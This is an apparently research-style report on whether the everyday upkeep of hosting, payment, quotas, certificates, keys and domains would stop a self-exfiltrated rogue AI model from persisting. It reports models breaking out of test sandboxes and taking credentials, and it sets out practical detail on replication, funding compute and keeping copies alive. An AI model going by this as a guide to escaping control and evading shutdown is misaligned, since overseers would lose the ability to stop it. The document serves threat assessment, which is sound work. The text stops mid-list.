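# Routine Operational Dependencies as a Limit on Rogue AI Persistence

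## What a copied model needs in order to keep running

Software that runs on the internet needs regular upkeep. Someone has to pay its hosting bill, renew its domain name and security certificates, answer the provider's questions about the account and keep usage below the provider's limits. If that person stops, the software tends to go offline eventually, even if nobody attacks it or chooses to switch it off. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have long worried about a model that copies itself out of its developer's control and keeps running elsewhere. Such a model would need the same upkeep, and how much this would limit it is an open question.

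Suppose a copy of a model has reached a rented server. The files are on the disk, the processors are suitable, and somebody's account has been charged for the first month. For the model to still be running there in ninety days, the rental has to renew at least twice, on a card or balance that still works. The provider has to keep the account open, which may require answering a request for identity documents or a complaint about unusual traffic. If the machine reboots, something has to start the model again. If the model earns money or stores data through other services, its access keys for them have to stay valid. A competent human administrator would find none of this difficult, but missing one item can be enough to take the server down.

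### Weights, agents and rogue models

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, stored in practice as a set of files. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given suitable processors and enough memory to hold them. Running a model to produce output is called inference. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it act over many steps. This software, called a scaffold or harness, executes each command the model writes, feeds back the result and prompts the model for its next step.

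Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights to machines its developer does not control. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* describes how the model may then run on outside hardware, where further training can remove its safety training. A rogue model is one running outside the control of its developer and any authorised operator, however the weights got there.

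A model's weights can be moved separately from its scaffold, the software that runs it as an agent. In the discussion under *but have the weights left the server*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter notes that AI companies almost certainly run inference, the scaffold and the agent's commands on separate computers, so an agent that breaks out of the computer where its commands run has not reached the weights. Another commenter suggests that an agent could move only its scaffold and keep calling the developer's servers for inference as long as it held valid credentials. That agent would need no processors of its own, but the developer could stop it by cancelling the credentials. A copy that includes the weights does not need the developer's servers, but it has to find its own hardware.

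### How much hardware

A model's weights take up memory roughly equal to the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the file) multiplied by the space each one occupies. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, among the largest models whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The chipmaker AMD puts the files at about 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter, and has run the model on eight of its MI355X processors. Each processor has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the eight together can hold the weights and have about 0.7 terabytes left for working data. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters at any one step, which reduces computation but saves little memory, because different steps use different parameters and all of them must be readily accessible.

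Northflank, a cloud hosting company, reports that Moonshot has published no minimum but recommends 64 or more processors for production use, which means serving many customers at once. A rogue model would mostly serve itself, so eight processors is probably the more relevant figure.

Small models need far less hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues ran a model of 27 billion parameters on a single A100, a datacentre processor that Nvidia introduced in 2020. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, studied even less powerful hardware, internet-connected devices of the kind found in homes, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A model of 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware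 they tried.

At an assumed two dollars per processor per hour, running a model for ninety days (2,160 hours) costs about $4,300 on one processor and $34,600 on eight. This creates a trade-off for rogue AI persistence, because the models most likely to manage their own upkeep are also the most expensive to run. The trade-off is getting milder, though. Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters and under to reach the replication ability of much larger ones by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their past rate.

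### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The usual name for the worrying ability is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave it a definition in 2023. According to Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

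- earn money, for instance by freelance work or by crime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues left escape off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if somebody leaked or stole the weights. A model could therefore meet the definition without being able to get past its developer's security.

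The list also sets no length of time. When Kinniment and colleagues explain why ARA would matter, they ask what a system might do with years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies, but none of the four abilities amounts to keeping a copy online for years. Adaptation covers part of it, since a model that notices a declined payment and finds another way to pay has adapted. But much upkeep consists of doing a known task on the right day, before anything has failed, and a system might be good at recovering from obstacles and still be poor at this.

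### Getting out, getting started, copying and persisting

Discussions of rogue AI often run together four achievements that call for different skills and have different evidence behind them.

To escape, a model must get past the controls that separate it from the outside world. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists breaking out of a test environment as something that has already happened and full escape as hypothetical. The best-known breakout occurred in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under test got past the controls that isolated them from the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and private evaluation data. IT Brief reported that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, in which Claude models had also reached real systems,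 and found no evidence that Claude had tried to exfiltrate itself.

The July incident provides little evidence about what a copied model needs to keep running. The agents ran as part of OpenAI's own evaluations, so OpenAI supplied the computing power throughout, and the agents never had to pay for hosting or pass an account check. When the company understood what was happening, it could begin stopping the evaluation runs.

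To turn the copied files into a working agent, something has to install inference software that suits the processors, load the weights and launch the scaffold. For a model the size of Kimi K3, this includes dividing the weights correctly among eight processors. AMD published a guide to this job for engineers.

Copying repeats the process on another machine. Zhou and Freeman found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified evaluations. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

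Persisting means continuing to run for weeks or months. A model could escape, start up and copy itself without error, then stop running on day 31 because the payment card for its rented server had expired. An experiment that ends when the new copy produces its first output cannot detect such a failure.

### One copy or many

Whether a rogue model has persisted depends on whether one is counting instances or lineages. An instance is one running copy, and a lineage is all the copies descended from the first. Suppose the model on the rented server starts a second copy with another provider in week three, and the first server goes down in week five over an unpaid bill. The first instance has failed to persist, but the lineage is still running. If the second copy starts a third, the lineage may be no worse off than before.

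Suppose each copy has a one-in-ten chance of lasting ninety days, and the copies fail independently. With ten copies, the chance that at least one remains after ninety days is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This result depends heavily on the copies failing independently. If all ten draw on the same payment card, they all stop when the bank cancels it, so the extra copies help very little. A lineage can also outlive all its early members if each instance starts, on average, more than one working successor before it stops.

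### The dependencies

An operational dependency is an outside service, credential or payment without which deployed software stops working. Upkeep is the recurring work of keeping such dependencies in order. The main ones for software on a rented server are these:

| What it is | What ends it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server and processors | The rental term runs out, the hardware fails, or the provider suspends service | Hosting provider |
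| Account with a provider, including know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who the customer is | A check goes unanswered, or the provider closes the account | Hosting provider |
| Means of payment | The card expires, the balance runs out, or the issuer blocks it | Bank, card issuer or payment company; the cardholder |
| Quota (a ceiling on usage) | Usage reaches the ceiling, or the provider lowers it | Hosting provider |
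| Keys and tokens for other services | The expiry date passes, or the issuer cancels them | The service that issued them |
| Certificate (proof of a server's identity to those who connect to it) | The expiry date passes, or the issuer withdraws it | Certificate authority |
| Domain name | The registration runs out, or the registrar suspends it | Registrar or registry, sometimes on a court's order |
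| Network connection | The contract ends, or the operator blocks traffic | Network operator or hosting provider |

Not every deployment needs everything in the table. A model that only makes outgoing connections doesn't need its own domain name or certificate, but a rented server always comes with an account and a bill. The table leaves out the weights because a file on a disk doesn't expire. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, wants weights, credentials, money, computing power and network access to be separately revocable, but concedes that nobody can recall weights once they are openly available.

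Most rows of the table include two ways to lose a dependency. It lapses when nobody renews, pays for or confirms it, and it is revoked when a provider or authority deliberately withdraws it. For example, a payment card lapses when it reaches its expiry date and is revoked when the bank blocks it after a fraud report. The server goes down in both cases. Lapses happen by default, usually on a date known in advance, even if the provider doesn't suspect that its customer is an AI model. Revocation requires somebody to notice a problem, identify the right account and have the authority to act. Good upkeep prevents most lapses, but it can't stop a provider that has decided to withdraw service.

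A dependency can also differ in its effect, either causing friction, which slows a rogue model or raises its costs, or providing containment, which reliably stops it. A monthly bill is friction for a model with an income, but may be containment for one that has no way to pay. The same obstacle can stop one instance while only slowing its lineage. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a replicator running on household devices, with no rented server, might take days to double in number but would still be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

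### The claim

This report examines the claim that routine operational dependencies would contain rogue models even if nobody were looking for them. The argument is that a model outside its developer's control can persist only through constant upkeep, much of which requires a legal identity and a working means of payment. Because a rogue model has no legal identity and makes mistakes, it would lose the services it depends on within weeks or months.

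The argument above combines scattered remarks, and nobody seems to have published it in quite that form. Participants in online discussions of ARA have said, for example, that agents struggle to register for cloud services, or that a rogue model would have to compete for processors with much richer buyers. The AI commentator Hetzscholdt comes closest to the full argument, writing in September 2026 that no frontier model could yet replicate from end to end, and that the main obstacles were identity checks and durable persistence rather than raw capability.

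Zhou and Freeman's results, published a month later, undercut the remark about replication, at least under simplified conditions. They concern copying, so they do not settle the remark about persistence. Hetzscholdt does not infer containment from that remark. In the same essay, he warns that payment systems built for AI agents let models fund their own computing power, and he predicts that shutdown will stop being a reliable universal control between roughly 2027 and 2032. One can therefore accept that upkeep is a real obstacle today and still reject the conclusion that it will remain one.

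## Dependencies that expire: certificates, keys and domain names

Certificates, access keys and domain names can all expire on a fixed date. If the need for routine upkeep alone could stop a rogue model, expiry dates should be one of the ways it happens. Certificates look the most promising of the three because the industry is shortening their lifetimes. A server that used to need a new certificate about once a year will soon need one every few weeks.

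### What a certificate proves

When a browser opens a website, Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts the connection, also checks that the server is entitled to the domain name in the address bar. The server sends a certificate, a file that pairs a domain name with a public key, and then signs part of the exchange with the matching private key. The private key never leaves the server, so someone who had copied only the certificate could not produce that signature.

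Anyone could make such a file, so the browser also looks for the signature of a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks applicants and issues certificates. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes how the browser follows a chain of signatures from the site's certificate, through the authority's intermediate certificate, to a root certificate that came with the browser.

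A rogue model doesn't need a legal identity to get an ordinary certificate. According to *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues, 2019), the authority that issues a domain-validated certificate, by far the most common type, has to check only that the applicant controls the domain, not who the applicant is. Two rarer types do require a check of real-world identity, but a website can do without them.

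Once a server's certificate expires, browsers show visitors a warning instead of the site, and most other programs refuse to connect. A model on that server would keep running and could still open connections to other machines.

### Automatic renewal

Getting a certificate used to be a manual job. The operator generated a request, pasted it into the certificate authority's web page, followed instructions to prove control of the domain, then downloaded and installed the certificate. In informal tests, Barnes and colleagues found that webmasters often needed one to three hours to do this.

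ACME, the protocol they published in 2019, gives this work to a program, the ACME client, which usually runs on the web server. The client first creates a pair of cryptographic keys and uses them to open an account with the authority. It can supply contact details, but the protocol makes them optional. Getting a certificate then takes four steps:

1. The client sends an order that lists the domain names the certificate should cover.
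2. The authority replies with a challenge, such as publishing a particular value in the domain's DNS records or at a particular address on the website. The client does so, and the authority checks the result.
3. The client sends a certificate signing request, which contains the public key for the new certificate.
4. The authority issues the certificate, and the client downloads and installs it.

To renew, the client repeats the order before the old certificate expires. Typically, no human takes part at any stage. Newer clients also support ACME Renewal Information (ARI), which lets the authority tell the client when to renew, so nobody has to choose a date.

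Renewing a certificate depends on keeping the domain. An authority may rely on an earlier check of the domain, but the period for which it can do so is shrinking too. *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, published by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, puts this period at 30 days now and seven hours by 2028. In practice, the client will have to prove control again at every renewal, and a server that has lost its domain name will lose its certificate soon afterwards. Let's Encrypt has also been working on a check that uses the same DNS entry for every renewal. The client would then not need permission to edit the domain's records, which for many users is the hardest part to automate.

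### The lifetime schedule

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, decides how long a certificate may last. In April 2025 its members voted to shorten the maximum in stages. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 of the 30 authorities that voted were in favour and five abstained, while all four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted yes. Under the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (2026), the maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. The limit on how long a domain check may be reused falls on the same dates, to 200, 100 and finally 10 days. The CA/Browser Forum (2026) noted in a later ballot that the 200-day limit on reuse was already in force.

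Certificate authorities can set shorter lifetimes than the rules require. DigiCert, a large commercial authority, stays just inside the limit, with a maximum of 199 days now and 99 days from 1 March 2027. Let's Encrypt sets much shorter lifetimes, with a default of 90 days since 2015 and an option of six days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Under its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), the default will drop to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days in February 2028.

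The number of renewals a year is 365 divided by the number of days between them. Waiting until the last day of a certificate's lifetime would require the fewest renewals, but would leave no time to fix a failed attempt. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing about two thirds of the way through the lifetime, which requires about 50% more renewals than waiting until the last day.

| Lifetime | Where it applies | Renewals a year, on the last day | Renewals a year, at two thirds |
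|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Industry maximum until March 2026 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 200 days | Industry maximum from March 2026 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 100 days | Industry maximum from March 2027 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 90 days | Let's Encrypt default until February 2027 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 64 days | Let's Encrypt default from February 2027 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 47 days | Industry maximum from March 2029 | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| 45 days | Let's Encrypt default from February 2028 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
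| 6 days | Let's Encrypt option | 61 | 91 |

The CA/Browser Forum ballot justifies shorter certificate lifetimes by arguing that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less reliable with age, and that browsers enforce expiry dates far more dependably than they detect revoked certificates. It also mentions better automation as a side benefit. None of these reasons concerns absent operators, but the automation matters most for a rogue model, because the tools that make frequent renewal manageable for a legitimate business work equally well for anyone else.

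### Access keys and tokens

Unlike a certificate, which lets strangers trust a server, an access key lets a program use somebody else's service. Most online services have an application programming interface (API), through which other programs send them requests. Each request includes an API key, a long random string, so that the service can identify which account to charge and what to allow. An agent that rented servers, sent email and took payments through online services would probably hold several API keys.

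Many API keys have no expiry date and work until somebody deletes them. Others expire after a period the account holder chose when creating them. Security teams often replace keys on a schedule even when nothing forces them to, a practice known as rotation. They create a new key, move every program to it and only then delete the old one. If they delete it too early, any program they overlooked stops working.

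Access tokens do the same job as keys but tend to last only hours or minutes. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to an account, a program can also receive a longer-lived refresh token, which it sends to the service only to get a new access token when the current one expires. Standard software libraries do this automatically, so an access token that expires every hour adds little burden.

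The refresh token itself can also stop working, for example because it has gone unused for too long or the account holder has changed the password. The program then needs a fresh login, which may involve a password, a code sent to a phone and a click on a consent page. This happens less often than the hourly expiry, but recovering from it is much harder to automate.

Refresh tokens also cause a problem for copies. Some services issue a new refresh token each time a program uses the old one, and treat any second use of the old one as a sign of theft. If a rogue model copies itself together with its stored credentials, both instances have the same refresh token. The first to use it receives a replacement, and when the other tries the old one, the service may cancel access for both. Human administrators run into the same problem when they clone a server. Giving each copy its own credentials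 solves it, but the number of logins to set up and maintain then grows with the number of copies.

Account closure is a greater threat to a rogue model's persistence than key expiry. When an account closes, for example over an unpaid bill, all of its keys and tokens stop working, including those with no expiry date. Rotating keys on schedule doesn't prevent this, and the model can't create new ones afterward because that requires access to the account.

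### Domain names

Buying a domain name means registering it for a fixed term, usually one to ten years. A registry keeps the master list of names for each ending, such as .com, and registrars sell registrations to the public. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, sets common rules for .com and most other endings that don't belong to a country. National endings such as .uk and .de have their own rules. Once a name is registered, the Domain Name System (DNS) translates it into the numerical IP address of a server, using records that the holder keeps with a DNS provider.

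Renewing a domain name is mostly a matter of paying for it. Registrars generally offer to renew automatically by charging a stored card, so a name can lapse because the card has expired, even if the holder meant to keep it. A holder who pays for ten years at the start doesn't have to renew for a decade, far longer than the weeks or months that matter for persistence.

ICANN also requires registrars to verify the holder's email address or telephone number within 15 days of a new registration. If the holder doesn't respond, the registrar must suspend the name or verify the details manually. The holder can also lose the name by deliberately supplying false details or by ignoring questions about them for more than 15 days. The routine check shows that a mailbox or telephone works, not who is using it, so in practice an agent needs to keep reading its email.

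A domain holder who misses a renewal still has time to fix it. Under ICANN's rules, the registrar must send reminders about a month and about a week before the expiry date, and another within five days after it. For a .com name, the registrar can then keep the expired registration for up to 45 days, during which the holder can usually still renew. The website and email often stop working early in this period, and the registrar must interrupt them for at least its last eight days. If the registrar deletes the name, the former holder has a 30-day redemption period to recover it, normally for a much higher fee. Five days after that period ends, the name becomes available to anyone. This can be as late as 80 days after expiry, although registrars often auction expired names sooner.

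Losing a domain name does more damage than losing a certificate. Visitors can't find the server by name, and the ACME client can't pass the challenge needed to renew the certificate. Email to addresses at that domain also stops, including password resets and billing notices from other providers. An agent that had registered all its accounts with such an address could then miss warnings about its other services.

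Any program that knew the server's IP address could still reach it. This used to be difficult in browsers, because the certificate covered only the domain name and few authorities would issue one for an IP address. Let's Encrypt (2025) issued its first certificate for an IP address in July 2025, and such certificates have been generally available since January 2026. They last only six days, so they are practical only with automatic renewal. An IP address also normally belongs to the hosting provider, so the server's operator loses it when the rental ends, whereas a domain name's holder can point it at a new server in minutes.

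### Which of these a rogue model needs

A model that runs a shop, public website or paid service has to accept connections from strangers, so in practice it needs a domain name they can find and a certificate their browsers will accept. A model that only makes outgoing connections needs neither. It can fetch web pages, call APIs, send messages through an email provider and pick up work from a freelance site. The server it connects to presents the certificate, and the model's software checks it against a list of trusted root certificates, which comes with the operating system and goes out of date over years rather than weeks.

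A rogue model that needed an income might have to serve the public to earn it, but even then it might not need its own domain. Many hosting companies let customers publish a site under the company's own domain and manage the certificate for them. These customers have no domain or certificate to renew, but they depend on one more account that the provider can close.

Copies that communicate only with one another don't need publicly trusted certificates either. Any organisation can run a private certificate authority that its own machines trust, although other people's browsers will reject its certificates. The CA/Browser Forum requirements, including the limits on certificate lifetimes, don't apply to private authorities. Feisty Duck, a publisher specialising in web security, expects some legitimate companies to move internal systems to private authorities rather than automate the renewal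 of public certificates.

Household devices like those Zhou and Freeman studied would mostly make only outgoing connections, because home routers normally block incoming connections that no device on the home network has requested. A replicator made up of such devices could do without a domain name or public certificate, and so have none to renew. But it couldn't easily run a public service, and its copies would need some way to find one another.

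Access keys are harder to avoid than certificates or domain names, though their expiry dates matter less. An agent that only makes outgoing connections gets nearly everything it needs from other people's services, and most of those services require a key, a token or a login.

### Shorter lifetimes and automation

Shorter certificate lifetimes could help contain a rogue model that does serve the public if its operator renews them by hand. Barnes and colleagues reported that manual renewal takes one to three hours each time. That comes to about one to three hours a year with 398-day certificates and eight to 23 hours with 47-day ones, before allowing for any safety margin. More renewals also create more chances for mistakes. If an operator, human or AI, forgets one renewal in fifty, the chance of getting through a year without a lapse is 98 per cent with one renewal and 0.98⁸, or about 85 per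 cent, with eight.

Nearly all operators will respond to shorter certificate lifetimes by automating renewal. Let's Encrypt chose 90 days in 2015 to strongly encourage automation while leaving manual renewal possible. It advises against manual renewal altogether, and is comfortable with shorter lifetimes now that the tools have matured. Feisty Duck expects that software and hardware vendors will all have to support ACME. Once an ACME client is set up, an ordinary scheduled program renews the certificate, so an agent doesn't have to remember the renewal date or even be running when it arrives. The program would do the same for an operator who had died, lost interest or never been authorised to run the server.

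Automated renewal can fail too, particularly when it runs at a fixed interval. Helme (2026), in *The First Reduction in Their History*, thinks many older set-ups renew every 60 days, which made sense for 90-day certificates. That schedule renews a 64-day certificate four days before it expires, but with 45-day certificates it leaves the site with an expired certificate for 15 days out of every 60. Heaton (2026), in *Let's Encrypt certificates drop to 64 days in February*, reports a test by the website DevOps Daily in which current versions of three common clients renewed a 64-day certificate around day 42, as they should. Some older set-ups of one client, acme.sh, would have renewed only after the certificate had expired.

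These faults are real but take a long time to appear. A server with a 60-day timer and a Let's Encrypt certificate issued today would receive its first 45-day certificate between mid-February and mid-April 2028. That certificate would expire between the start of April and the end of May. If nothing else went wrong, the server would run unattended for about sixteen months before its first certificate failure. A client with ARI would avoid that failure.

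An unscheduled change is a harder test, and one is now under way. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) that from 15 March 2027 its browser will reject certificates whose authorities use P-256, a common type of cryptographic key. Hurst counted about 23 per cent of unexpired certificates on the web as affected. The authorities have a lot to do before the deadline, but most site operators do not. Hurst expects nearly all the affected certificates to expire before March anyway, and most sites to change over at a routine renewal without anyone noticing.

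The operator most at risk is one who installed a 199-day certificate by hand in December 2026. If it came from an affected authority, Chrome would start rejecting it about three months before it expires, and the operator would have to learn of the change and act on it. If the server renews its certificate automatically, the operator doesn't need to know, provided the authority has switched to a different key in time. A rogue model serving the public would benefit from the authority's switch as much as any other operator. To keep its certificate, it would need a working renewal client, a server that stays up and a domain name that somebody has paid for.

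## Dependencies that a provider grants: accounts, payment and quotas

A certificate authority will issue an ordinary certificate to anyone who controls the domain, but a hosting company has much more freedom to choose its customers. It can ask who they are, limit how much they use and close their accounts if they stop paying. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), makes several of these decisions before a customer has a server that can run an AI model, and more afterwards.

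### Opening an account

According to AWS's instructions, a new customer enters an email address, a password and contact details, accepts a customer agreement, then adds a payment method and a billing address. AWS then sends a code to the customer's phone. It may also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated sign-ups. Some customers in India are asked for further verification. Activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours.

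Each of these checks is narrow. AWS emails a code to check that the customer can read the mailbox, and sends a text message or calls to check that the customer can be reached at the telephone number. It tests the card by placing a small hold on it for three to five days, and the billing address has to match the bank's records.

The ordinary steps for opening an AWS account don't require a passport or other identity document. AWS relies instead on checks by banks, which generally have to identify the people they issue cards to, and by telephone companies, which in many countries have to identify their subscribers. A rogue model would probably find it harder to get a card and a telephone number than to fill in the sign-up form.

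The details needed to open and pay for an account would have to come from a person or a company, either a willing helper or a victim, and the difference affects how long the account lasts. A helper can answer the provider's questions and replace an expired card. A victim is likely to notice a large charge on the next statement and dispute it. The bank then blocks the card, and the provider looks into the account.

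AWS can also ask for more information later. It tells customers whose activation is delayed to check their email for further questions, and gives similar advice to customers who are suspended but owe nothing. As with a domain name, an agent would have to keep reading its email, even if it paid every bill on time.

### Permission to use GPUs

AI models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many calculations at once. A new AWS account typically can't start a server with a GPU because of a quota, which AWS measures in virtual processors (vCPUs). In the edition for AWS's separate European cloud, *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default quota of five vCPUs for ordinary servers and zero for the P and G families, which have GPUs. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* lists the same defaults for spot servers, spare capacity that AWS sells at a discount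 and can take back at short notice. The quotas apply separately in each region, and AWS rejects any attempt to exceed one.

The customer therefore has to request an increase. An AWS server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs counts as 192 vCPUs, while the smallest servers with a single GPU count as four. AWS seems to approve small increases automatically but review large ones, and it may ask about the intended use and refuse if the use is unclear, according to an answer to *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests* on its question forum. TU Delft, a Dutch university that guides its researchers through the same process, reports that AWS usually handles requests in less than a working day.

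A small model on one GPU might therefore get its quota without any of the provider's employees reading the request. The provider would be more likely to ask about the purpose of a request for eight GPUs to run a large model. Current language models can easily describe a plausible project, and people already use them to help prepare quota requests. In *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, Jamison (2026) published instructions for an AI assistant to find the right quota codes and generate the commands for a request, arguing that start-ups find the process complex and easy to get wrong. The provider might still refuse an account with no history and no known company behind it.

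Google similarly tells customers, in Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas*, to request a quota for each GPU model in each region, but it also tells them to request a global quota for GPUs of all types. For servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and later data-centre GPUs, the document lists quotas only for customers who commit to a period of use or accept servers that Google can interrupt. Those GPUs have the most memory, so this restriction mainly affects large models. Even a customer with enough quota may be unable to get GPUs if the region has run out.

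Google's free-trial terms, quoted in a reply to the developer forum post *Can't create instances with GPUs*, rule out both adding GPUs and requesting a larger quota. In another post, *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a customer with active billing wanted one GPU to train a Korean text-to-speech model and expected to spend $35 to $140 a month. The global quota was zero, the web page allowed a new value only "between 0 and 0", and Google's system automatically rejected a request made by command. An ordinary customer with a modest, legitimate project can therefore fail at this step, though one post isn't evidence of how common this is.

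Quotas limit a rogue model's growth more than its persistence. A customer already running a GPU server doesn't need a larger quota to keep it, and both AWS and Google raise some quotas as a customer's usage grows. But to run ten eight-GPU servers on AWS, a lineage would need 1,920 vCPUs of quota, or several accounts, each with its own card, telephone number and mailbox.

The default quota of zero also applies only to GPUs and other specialised hardware. Five vCPUs on ordinary servers are enough to run a small model slowly, since Zhou and Freeman ran a 9-billion-parameter model on household devices. In practice, large models cannot be run this way.

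Providers also set rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can make in a given time. A program that exceeds a limit gets an error and can usually retry after a short wait, which standard software libraries do automatically. A model that runs its own weights faces no rate limit on inference. It would face rate limits only when it used other companies' services, and these would slow it rather than stop it.

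### The monthly bill

Hourly GPU prices vary widely. In June 2025 AWS cut its standard price for a server with eight H100s to about $55 an hour, or just under $7 per GPU. Smaller rental firms were then charging roughly $2 to $3 an hour for the same GPU, and around 50 cents for a gaming GPU. Because prices change quickly, the table shows the bill for a month of continuous use, about 730 hours, at a range of hourly prices.

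| Price per GPU per hour | One GPU, per month | Eight GPUs, per month |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $365 | $2,920 |
| $2 | $1,460 | $11,680 |
| $7 | $5,110 | $40,880 |
| $14 | $10,220 | $81,760 |

A compressed 9-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming GPU, so it costs a few hundred dollars a month to run. The 27-billion-parameter model that Air and colleagues ran on a single A100 would cost between one thousand and a few thousand dollars a month.

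The largest open-weight models cost far more to run. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, less than half the size of Kimi K3's weights. Kimi K3 therefore needs more GPUs or newer ones with more memory, and either raises the price. At an assumed $14 per GPU per hour, eight GPUs would cost about $82,000 a month. A cheaper rental firm might charge a fraction of that, but probably still well over $10,000.

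Nearly the whole bill is for GPUs. At eight cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for a cloud disk, storing Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would cost about $125 a month. A rogue model has to pay the full bill every month, whether or not it can earn that much.

People are also more likely to notice a larger bill. A charge of $365 on a company's cloud account could go unnoticed for some time, but someone in the finance department will probably ask about a charge of $82,000.

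### When a payment fails

Large cloud providers normally charge customers at the end of the month for what they have used, in effect lending them money. A customer whose card stops working in the middle of January may not hear about it until early February. AWS can shorten this delay, because its customer agreement allows it to bill more often when it suspects fraud or thinks the customer may not pay.

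A customer who acts in time can easily fix a failed payment by logging in, replacing the card and paying the overdue invoice. If AWS has already suspended the account, paying in full by credit card restores services within a few minutes. Customers who use another payment method have to contact AWS support, and reactivation can take up to 24 hours. But in the comments below AWS's instructions, one business owner reported paying two invoices in September 2025 and still being locked out, with no help from telephone support.

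A customer who does nothing loses the account in stages:

| Provider | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Suspends the account; the customer has 30 days to reinstate it | Closes the account; after 60 more days the closure is permanent and AWS deletes the content |
| Liquid Web | May suspend the account and take its servers offline | Terminates the account and deletes all server data once an invoice is 28 days unpaid |
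| Wasabi | Sends reminders for 30 days, usually with services still running | May suspend the account from day 31, then terminate it |

Liquid Web sells hosting and Wasabi, whose *Pay-Go* describes its billing, sells storage, so their services differ somewhat from each other and from AWS's. AWS's 30 days start at the suspension, not at the missed payment. If AWS suspended an account on 1 March, it would close the account on 31 March and could delete the content from 30 May.

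Those three months would give a human administrator plenty of time, since they can log in from a laptop while the server is down, but a rogue model may be running on the suspended server. According to an older answer on AWS's forum, under *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, suspension cuts the customer off from stored data and running servers and makes every request to AWS's services fail, although AWS doesn't immediately shut the servers down or delete anything. Liquid Web takes servers offline. In either case, a lone instance would probably lose its means of paying the overdue bill.

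A lone instance therefore has only the warning period before suspension in which to act, which is about 30 days with Wasabi. The months between suspension and deletion help only if somebody else can act, such as a human helper or another instance that runs elsewhere and has the login details. This is one of the clearer advantages of a lineage over a single copy, though it disappears if every copy pays with the same card.

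Deletion would destroy the copy of the weights on that account, but not copies elsewhere. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the main loss would be the agent's own notes, credentials and unfinished work.

### Smaller firms and prepaid services

Besides the large clouds, many smaller companies rent out GPUs. Some own data centres, while others run marketplaces where owners of spare hardware rent it to strangers. They tend to charge less and have simpler quotas, or none, so a new customer can often rent a GPU on the first day. To check identity, some ask for company documents before renting out a large machine, while others ask for little beyond an email address and a payment.

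Many of these firms sell prepaid credit and deduct the cost of a server from the customer's balance as the server runs. Since the firm isn't lending anything, it has less commercial reason to find out who the customer is. It still has some reason to check, because it can lose money if the customer uses a stolen card and the cardholder reverses the payment.

Prepayment makes lapses more abrupt. When the balance reaches zero, the server typically stops within minutes or hours, and some firms delete the stored files soon afterwards. At $2 an hour each, a $1,000 balance would keep eight GPUs running for about two and a half days, or one GPU for nearly three weeks. A prepaid customer therefore has to pay more often than one billed monthly in arrears, or deposit a larger sum in advance. Most firms offer automatic top-ups from a stored card, but a customer who uses them depends on a card again.

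Smaller firms also offer less continuity. A marketplace machine can become unavailable when its owner reclaims it or switches it off, and the customer then has to set everything up again on another one. A rogue model would often find it easier to get access to a prepaid service than to a large cloud, but the prepaid service would cut it off sooner if it ran out of money.

### What the law requires

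Most of the checks described so far are commercial choices. Banks have long had a legal duty to know their customers, and in January 2024 the US government proposed a similar duty for cloud providers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American companies that rent out computing power, and their foreign resellers, to run a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect:

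- the customer's name and address, and for a company the names of anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it;
- the means and source of payment, including a cryptocurrency wallet if the customer used one;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account.

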